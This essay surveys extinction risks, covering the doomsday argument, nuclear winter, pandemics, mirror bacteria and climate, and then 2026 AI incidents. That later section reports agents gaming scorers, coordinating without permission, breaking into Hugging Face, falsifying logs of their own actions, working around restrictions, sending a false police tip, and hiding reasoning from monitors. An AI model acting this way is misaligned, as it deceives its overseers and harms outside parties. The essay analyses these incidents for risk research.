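If you treat today as a random year in humanity's total lifespan, with 200,000 years already past, the chance of extinction in the next 50 years is 50 / 200,050, or about 0.025%. But you could just as well treat yourself as a random birth. With 117 billion births in the past and about 6.5 billion in the next 50 years, the chance is then 6.5 / 123.5, or about 5%.

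The second answer is about 200 times the first, although both apply the same rule to the same species. The difference comes from population growth. Over 200,000 years, people had an average of about 585,000 babies a year, compared with about 130 million now. A randomly chosen birth is therefore much more likely to be recent than a randomly chosen year, which would probably fall in the Stone Age. The answer depends on how one makes the random choice, as it does with the random chord in a circle.

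Lacki considers births the more natural measure, because in a growing population most of the people who ask how old humanity is will live near the end of the period. That is a good reason to distrust the 0.025% figure, but it doesn't establish the 5% figure, which still faces Dieks and Olum's objection that a species with more births gives you more chances to be born into it.

The estimated risk also depends on the starting date. Counting from the first nuclear weapons in 1945 would raise the 50-year estimate to 38%, while counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* would lower it to 0.0025%. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, objects to using recent landmarks such as nuclear weapons, because people choose them after the fact. Similarly, someone in Barcelona could choose the Mediterranean as a landmark, count the few people living between the sea and their own home, and wrongly conclude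 that few people live further north.

Simpson also offers a version of the doomsday argument meant to withstand Dieks and Olum's reply. It treats you as a random draw from the inhabitants of all planets, like a numbered ball drawn from the mixed contents of many urns. A low number then suggests that most urns held few balls, however many balls there are in total. Simpson estimates a yearly risk of about 0.2%, or nearly 10% over 50 years. He calls this a "global catastrophic risk", but the calculation concerns how many humans will ever be born, so the risk is one of extinction. The result depends on assumptions about the populations of other planets, and we know of only one inhabited planet.

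Gott defends his rule mainly by its record of correct predictions. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) describes applying it to all 313 heads of state and government in power on 27 May 1993. His 95% range was right for 295 of the 312 whose outcomes were settled, or 94.6%. Of the 44 New York plays and musicals running that day, 40 had since closed, and the range was right for all 40. These are good results, but the top of each range is about 1,500 times the bottom. They also don't test how well the rule predicts something as rare as extinction within 50 years, which has a probability of 1 in 4,000 under the version based on years.

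Olum found that the rule did worse for new shows. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, but for Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990, the true figure was about 78%. Lacki parodies Gott's 95% range with a "Noonday Argument": if we are not special, we are probably not in the exact middle of history, so after 109 billion births, we can be 95% confident that the number still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion. This is as valid as Gott's range, but it is consistent with both countless trillions of future people and none.

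The rule is most useful when you know nothing about a thing except its age. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, accepts that it has some truth but denies that it works for everything. For example, it would give a 14-year-old dog an even chance of living another 14 years, which nobody familiar with dogs would believe. Gott agrees that one shouldn't apply it only to the oldest dogs in a group. He also advises against using it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there at a special time, its beginning.

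Humanity may also be at a special time. As Olum points out, it hardly matters how many people lived and died before we became able to destroy ourselves. The danger comes from having that ability now without good safeguards. If people get through this period and settle other planets, they might survive for a very long time.

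## Whether nuclear war, pandemics or climate change could kill everyone

A disaster that killed 99.9% of the world's 8.3 billion people would leave about 8 million alive, which is within the range of estimates for the human population when farming began. Vermeer thinks the species could recover with only a few thousand survivors. The 8 million would also be harder to kill than the first victims, because many would live on remote islands, have full storehouses or carry a rare immunity, which might continue to protect them. A threat could cause human extinction only if it had some way of reaching these people.

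### Nuclear war and famine

In a nuclear war, famine could kill far more people than the explosions. Burning cities would send up soot, which absorbs sunlight. If the soot rose into the stratosphere, above the weather, rain could not wash it out, and it would darken and cool the ground for years. Scientists call this a nuclear winter.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the best-known estimate, by Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Xia's team assumed that 4,400 warheads would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. They used a climate model to calculate the change in the weather, and crop and fishery models to calculate the loss of food. In the simulation, farmland cooled by up to 15°C, and crops supplied about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war. If countries stopped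 trading food, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied (at 2010 population levels) would have no food by the end of the second year. The explosions would kill another 360 million.

Even by these estimates, about a billion people would still be alive and fed. Australia could still grow enough wheat for its own population in the simulation, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. The worst case in the famine research would therefore kill about four fifths of humanity. For humanity to go extinct, something else would have to kill nearly everyone in the places that could still grow food.

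The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Xia's team did not allow for greenhouses, hardier crops or foods that need little light, such as mushrooms. But they left out radioactive fallout, shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and the extra ultraviolet light that would get through a damaged ozone layer. The ultraviolet light would do much less harm than the famine. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia.

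The size of the war is uncertain too. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review ordered by the US Congress, covers scenarios of up to 2,000 warheads, less than half of Xia's total. The review's committee thought countries were more likely to use about half of their weapons than all of them.

### The dispute about soot

Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, studied a much smaller war than the one behind Xia's estimate, though people often contrast the two results. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018) simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded fifty bombs about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, nearly all of which stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon removed much of it.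 None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

Mills and colleagues had modelled the same war in 2014 and found one. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares the two studies.

| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material available to burn | Estimated from the population density of the target cities | Taken from a suburb of Atlanta |
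| Type of fire | Firestorm, in which many fires merge into one column | Mass fire without a firestorm |
| Soot | 5 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes |
| Starting height of the soot | About 9 to 13.5 km | Mostly below 9 km |
| Effect on climate | Coldest surface temperatures in 1,000 years | Small changes for a few years |

Both teams used the same climate model. When Reisner's team started it with the same soot at the same height as Mills, they got much the same cooling. So they disagree about how cities burn and how high the smoke rises, but hardly at all about what soot does once it reaches the stratosphere.

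Alan Robock, who worked on both the Mills and the Xia studies, objected that the Atlanta suburb could never have produced a firestorm. The target area had about 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre, and a firestorm needs about 4. He also objected that Reisner's team simulated only 40 minutes of fire, whereas Hiroshima burned for hours, and assumed dry air. In moist air, water vapour condenses in the rising smoke and releases heat, which lifts the smoke higher.

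In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner's team conceded that their earlier simulation had not produced a firestorm and that the effect of moisture needed more research. They ran new simulations with more fuel, but argued that a firestorm was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings there are concrete and the rubble would smother the flames. They also defended the simulation's short duration, arguing that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere rises early.

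Robock seems to be right about moisture. In later simulations of firestorms, soot could reach the stratosphere if the relative humidity was about 50% or more, as it is in most of the world for most of the year. But this matters only if there is a firestorm, and Mills's team assumed one without showing that a concrete city would produce one. Hiroshima, which had a firestorm, was largely wooden. Nagasaki had none, probably because of its uneven terrain.

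Later modelling has given intermediate results. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) simulated individual smoke plumes and fed the results into a global model. According to ZME Science, the simulated world cooled by 1 to 1.5°C if dense city centres burned, but by little or nothing if only suburbs did. In the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* (2026), researchers report that a small nuclear war on that border would cool the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of about 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States. The effects would last about six years.

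*Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (2025), which used a third model, assumed 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot and found lasting cooling, but also a brief warming of the land in the first summer. Robock reviewed the paper and asked for major revisions because the warming was unexplained. A second reviewer doubted that three runs of most scenarios were enough to establish it. These are ordinary scientific disagreements that more models would help to settle.

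Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university scientists have generally predicted severe cooling, while weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in a usable arsenal has influenced their judgment. He may be right, but their motives are not evidence of how much of Karachi would burn. A National Academies committee did not choose between the two sides. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and in how people would respond to the shortages. A United Nations panel is expected to report in 2027.

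Brian Toon, one of the scientists who first studied nuclear winter, said in the summary of his October 2026 lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), that estimates of deaths range from none to everyone on Earth. He thinks the failure of agriculture could kill nearly everyone. He supports this partly by comparison with the asteroid strike 66 million years ago, though he calls the asteroid's effects more extreme. Resolving the soot dispute could change the expected death toll by billions, but it would change the risk of extinction much less, because about a billion people survive even in Xia's worst case.

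### Natural and engineered disease

Travellers can carry a disease to places that no one would bomb. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, list Native American peoples whom European diseases almost destroyed. The Massachusett lost 86% of their population and the Western Abenaki 98%. These peoples had no immunity, and several new diseases often arrived together. A 98% loss worldwide would leave about 166 million people alive.

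Natural pandemics can cause a global catastrophe. The plague of Justinian in the sixth century is thought to have killed more than a tenth of the world's population. To cause extinction, a disease would also have to reach remote communities, kill even people with rare genetic resistance and defeat every medical countermeasure. Evolution often selects against such deadly diseases, since a germ that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread. Disease has wiped out a few other species, mostly amphibians, but the only mammal on Millett and Snyder-Beattie's list is a rat that lived on Christmas Island. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could kill everyone by itself.

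People who design a disease are not limited to what evolution favours. No known disease is extremely deadly, extremely contagious and resistant to all treatment, but each of these properties exists in some disease. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry that biotechnology could combine them in one. Even so, the diseases that spread most widely, such as chickenpox, infect a little over 95% of a population. If an equally contagious disease killed everyone it infected, up to 400 million people would survive. Fewer could survive if the disease spread widely before anyone fell ill, because communities can't isolate themselves from a danger they don't know about.

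Someone would also have to want to end humanity. Many states have had biological weapons programmes, but there is no evidence that any tried to build a weapon that could do this, and a government that hopes to win a war has good reason not to. A few small groups have wanted human extinction, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which sought biological weapons for that purpose but never came close to achieving it. Such groups could become more dangerous as biotechnology gets cheaper and easier to use.

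Millett and Snyder-Beattie made three rough estimates of the yearly risk.

| Source of the danger | Chance of the disaster per year | Assumed chance that it leads to extinction | Yearly risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on dangerous pathogens | 0.016% to 0.8% for a pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | Between 1 in 60 million and 1 in 1.25 million |
| Biological or chemical terrorism | 0.0014% for an attack that kills over 5 billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 700,000 |
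| Biological warfare | 0.0005% for a war that kills over 5 billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 million |

The terrorism estimate relies on a pattern in past attacks, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about a third as likely. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended this pattern to five billion deaths, although most recorded biological attacks killed nobody. The third column is supposed to give the chance that a disaster that kills most people would kill everyone. It is weaker still because its numbers are guesses, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie say of the 1 in 10,000 figure.

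### Mirror bacteria

In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, like gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins explain that the biologists feared such bacteria would resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

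This would remove several of people's protections against an ordinary disease. Bacteria living in soil and water could reach an island without an infected traveller. Rare genetic resistance might not help, because no human population has encountered such an organism. If the bacteria also killed crops and livestock, people who escaped infection could starve.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so nobody knows how well one would grow outside a laboratory or whether it would thrive in every environment. The biologists' warning of harm "of unprecedented scope and scale" stops short of predicting extinction. But their scenario comes closer than an ordinary pandemic to explaining how the last survivors might die, and prevention is unusually simple because the organism doesn't exist yet.

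### Climate change

Ord and MacAskill both conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. Luke Kemp and colleagues (2022) call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". These positions are compatible, since a risk can be both small and little studied. Kemp's team mainly argue that scientists should investigate the worst cases, and they stress that warming could make other dangers worse.

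The most likely outcomes have become somewhat less extreme. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the world by 2.5 to 4°C. But in one model, a type of low cloud that reflects sunlight could break up if carbon dioxide reached 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's level, and losing it could add another 8°C. The modelers say this result is very uncertain.

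Warming on that scale could cause famine and force billions of people to move, but it could cause extinction only if even the polar regions became uninhabitable. The loss of other species doesn't explain how everyone would die either. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a review whose authors expected civilisation to survive unless something as unlikely as the loss of 90% of biodiversity occurred. Kemp's argument is a good reason to study extreme warming, but it is not much evidence of extinction until someone describes how such warming would kill the last survivors.

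### Ord's estimates and Thorstad's criticism

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance that each of these threats would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. His estimates therefore include permanent collapse as well as extinction.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
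| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Ord says his estimates show only "the right order of magnitude". When he reviewed them in 2024, he thought the danger from nuclear war had risen and the danger from climate change had fallen, partly because the highest-emission futures had become less likely.

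The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high for the evidence behind them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work supports him on pandemics. Their three estimates, using the highest figure for research, add up to about 1 in 370,000 a year. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over a century is about 1 in 3,000 a year, more than a hundred times as large.

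Millett and Snyder-Beattie had already suggested an answer to this kind of objection. They called their estimates conservative because the estimates relied on past events and left out what they considered the main danger, new technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. Ord's figure is also close to the median estimate of 2% that participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave for extinction by an engineered pandemic before 2100. But that survey was informal, and people who attend such a conference probably worry about catastrophes more than most experts do. Biologists sometimes say that they can't publish the most alarming details without helping an attacker. This is a fair reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders can't check the estimate.

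Thorstad's objection therefore seems correct as a criticism of the published evidence, though the true risk could still be as high as Ord thinks. If the estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics both fell to zero, the total would fall only from about 18% to about 15%, assuming the other estimates stayed the same and the risks were independent. Most of the remaining risk would come from AI and from dangers nobody has identified.

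### Several disasters at once

One catastrophe can make another more likely or more deadly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could raise food prices sharply and bring down water and power systems far from the explosions. Governments would be overwhelmed and would struggle to contain an epidemic.

But even a series of disasters is unlikely to leave no survivors. If a nuclear winter killed 80% of people and a pandemic then killed 98% of the rest, about 33 million would be left. A third disaster that killed 99% of those would leave about 330,000, still far more than a few thousand. This calculation assumes that each disaster hits the survivors as hard as it would have hit the whole population. Hunger would make them more vulnerable to disease, but disease would have more difficulty reaching them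 once travel broke down. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that extinction remains "a very high bar", even for several threats together.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

Survivors who can feed themselves and have children could still die out later, after a bad harvest or an epidemic. Whether they do depends heavily on how many there are and how widely they are spread. If a thousand isolated communities each had a 99% chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance that all of them would die out would be about 1 in 23,000. A shared cause, such as soil full of mirror bacteria, would make their fates much less independent and extinction much more likely.

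If 8 million people survived and their population grew by 1% a year, it would reach 8 billion again in about 700 years. The survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked, including domesticated crops and animals, books, and huge quantities of refined metal in the ruins. But people have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution might have to rely on wood, water and salvaged equipment, which could slow recovery without making it impossible.

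Past disasters are only partial evidence of whether humanity could recover from a global collapse. Europe recovered after the Black Death killed more than a quarter of its people, but its farms, towns and governments had kept working. Many Native American societies did not recover in the same way, partly because colonists took their land. No society has had to rebuild after a worldwide collapse, so the chance of a permanent collapse is even harder to estimate than the chance of extinction.

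### Which threats have a route to extinction

All the threats in the table below could plausibly cause a global catastrophe, but researchers have described a route to extinction for only two of them, and only in outline.

| Threat | Described route to extinction | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No | A way to kill people where food still grows |
| Natural pandemic | No | A disease that reaches and kills every community |
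| Engineered pandemic | In outline | Evidence that anyone could make such a disease and that it would reach isolated people |
| Mirror bacteria | In outline | Evidence that they would thrive in nature and leave no safe refuge |
| Climate change | No | Warming that leaves no habitable region |

The missing step in the argument that nuclear war or climate change could kill everyone depends mostly on geography, which changes slowly. For engineered pandemics and mirror bacteria, that step depends on what biologists learn to make, which could change within a few years.

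## What the behaviour of current AI systems shows

Nobody has built superintelligence, but people can study existing AI systems. In 2026, those systems misbehaved often enough to give every side of the argument new evidence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its agents could hack by giving tens of thousands of them tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken in the specified way, so many agents were unintentionally given an impossible task.

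OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours, the agents had a general way to produce the right flag without doing the task, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read ExploitGym's paper and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI wasn't running. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

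Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify parts of them. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

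The agents' written reasoning gives little sign of a plot against people. When they discussed falsifying records, their stated aim was to trick the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the full report that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One of the worst examples was a malicious code change submitted with a misleading description. Still, the agents disobeyed OpenAI's instructions to use only the specified weakness.

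Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their investigation had serious limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long to read. They therefore gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the attackers ran on. These agents made mistakes, and the investigators can't rule out that the agents also lied. The other 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators had no chance to test. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded from the investigation how the behaviour arose in training, whether the attackers would have done something worse, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, wanted AI companies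 to give investigators the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

### Unintended actions by Claude

Anthropic also found that its models had attacked real targets, in some cases because of a mistake in the test setup. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs, and another published malicious software. An agent that attacks what it takes to be a simulated target is doing the task it was given, so these cases are mostly evidence of careless testing.

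The actions that Anthropic described in October are harder to explain this way. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the harm minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

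Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes further repairs, including a monitor that now watches for agents that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched its recent tests and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's standard enclosure to reach outside systems, though models had exploited mistakes staff made in setting it up. This is Anthropic's account of its own work, and it covers only what the company's searches could detect.

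### How often agents cheat

Incidents attract attention because they are unusual, so they don't show how common misconduct is. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results of 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios are set in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that was asked to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

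The table combines Gray Swan's own figures with others from Faisal and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
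| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, so capable AI doesn't have to cheat often. But even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that did a million tasks a day would cheat on 8,000 of them. The rate might also be higher outside the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes an earlier model, warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings, partly because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

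Other tests give less comforting results. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes simulated hacking tests with some safeguards deliberately switched off. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two older OpenAI models. OpenAI may have fixed this by version 6.2, or hacking tasks may lead to more misbehaviour than ordinary ones do. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking challenges. The strictest instructions against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

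Agents may also behave worse in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low rate of misbehaviour in a model tested alone is therefore little reassurance about a thousand copies working together, as in July.

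The UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes them harder to oversee.

### How fast AI is improving

Developers will have less time to correct these faults if AI improves quickly. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October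 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the reasoning.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week, mainly because of this assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress at Anthropic is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers good enough to replace its best human ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

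These forecasts depend heavily on an uncertain estimate of how much progress has accelerated. If 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, a doubled pace implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times (2 to the power of 0.8), but a pace of 1.4 times implies only about 1.3. In August, the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that its forecast dates had hardly changed. The group's record is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November they had instead underestimated the speed-up, since even their most aggressive model had put the chance of one as large as 1.7 times by then at less than 4%.

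Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

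METR's and Epoch's findings can both be right. METR's evidence came mostly from tasks with clear answers, while much of Epoch's work requires judgment, where Kapoor and colleagues also think AI lags. If AI research needs a lot of judgment, the AI Futures Project's dates are too early. But a model that falls short of an employee's standard can still save that employee a great deal of time, and the forecasts for 2027 depend on further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

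METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Takeover, fault or poor guide

People who fear a takeover see an early form of one in the July attack. Agents coordinated without permission, broke into someone else's systems and tried to falsify the evidence. They did this to pass a test, which fits MIRI's argument that power is useful for almost any goal. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also reports the concern that small offences may lead to larger ones. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. InternetUA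 mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

Other people see this behaviour as a fault that engineers can correct. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and left them a way to communicate, and Anthropic's test partner connected models to the internet by mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan think known precautions would have prevented the break-in. Gray Swan's results suggest that developers can make cheating much rarer. But repairing a test environment doesn't change what an agent would do in a badly designed one, and Anthropic's monitor can block an escape without removing the tendency to attempt it.

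Current systems may also be a poor guide to more capable ones. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists many cases of overreach and deception, but none in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. Setting up copies that could survive a determined effort to shut them down appeared to be well beyond the agents' abilities. An optimist can argue that companies will train later systems better, and a pessimist that later systems will behave well until they are able to win. Both should apply their argument consistently, so someone who dismisses the July attack because the agents were too primitive can't take much comfort from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%.

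### How far an incident should move a probability

Suppose you give a 20% chance to the hypothesis that present training yields AI that would seize control if it could. Then you hear about the July attack. By Bayes' rule, your new probability depends on the ratio r, which is how many times more likely such an attack is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

new probability = (0.2 × r) / (0.2 × r + 0.8)

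If the attack is twice as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, the probability rises to 33%. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, the probability rises to 23%. If you think an AI that wanted control would have avoided such a noisy attack, the ratio could be below 1. At 0.8, the probability falls to 17%.

The two sides disagree about that ratio because they disagree about how often agents with no tendency to seize control would still break into another company's computers when they had an impossible task and hundreds of other agents to copy. Both sides might agree that training which produces power-seeking AI would lead to an attack like the one in July 60% of the time. Someone who expects harmless training to lead to one 30% of the time gets a ratio of 2, while someone who expects it 50% of the time gets 1.2.

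Researchers could study that question directly by giving the same tasks to models with different training, or by removing the impossible tasks and checking whether the attacks stop. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine what drove the worst incidents and how training produced it. The August investigation could describe the agents' stated reasons but could not trace them to causes in training.

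More incidents don't always add much evidence. If the probability that training produces AI with a dangerous tendency starts at 20%, two independent incidents, each twice as likely if training does this as if it doesn't, would raise it to 50%. But if the same faulty test caused both incidents, the second would add very little. These figures are not the probability of extinction.

### Whether warnings would arrive in time

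The observations that would change the ratio most are ones that harmless and dangerous systems would be unlikely to share.

| Observation | Effect on concern | Would it arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents deceive people when this doesn't help with their task | Raises it | Yes, if they are clumsy |
| Misconduct returns in a better hidden form after developers train it away | Raises it | Only if monitoring improves as fast as the hiding |
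| Agents keep copies of themselves running against people's wishes | Raises it sharply | Perhaps not, because a takeover might be close |
| Developers find the cause in training and remove it, and the misconduct stops in unfamiliar settings too | Lowers it | Possibly, but each attempt may take months |
| More capable models cheat less even when they can't tell that anyone is testing them | Lowers it | Less likely as models get better at recognising tests |
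| Agents refuse to join in misconduct and report it to people | Lowers it | Yes, researchers can test this now |

In the July case, more than three months passed between the first sign of the behaviour and a partial public explanation. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The attack came in July, and the independent report, published on 26 August, still did not explain how the behaviour had arisen. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, developers might get only three or four more chances to learn at that speed before AI takes over most of their research. They could have many more if progress is slower, as Epoch's results might suggest.

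The most important warning might never come, because an AI could hide its dangerous intentions. If a dangerous AI had a 90% chance of giving itself away within a year, and a harmless one never raised a false alarm, a year without incidents would lower the earlier 20% probability to about 2%. But if the dangerous AI hid its intentions well enough to have only a 10% chance of giving itself away, the same year would lower the probability only to about 18%.

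## What surveys and forecasting tournaments have found

Because people can read the same account of an AI incident and reach very different probabilities of disaster, several organisations have collected estimates from many people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has done the most of this work. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists debated with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. It also surveys AI experts repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and collects forecasts from AI models for the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the project that Harford described.

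AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models one of the AI Impacts questions. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety, surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The table gives the median answer for each group.

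| Date | Sample | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | 169 experts and superforecasters | Human extinction from any cause | By 2100 | Experts 6%, superforecasters 1% |
| June–October 2022 | The same 169 | Global catastrophe from any cause | By 2100 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 9% |
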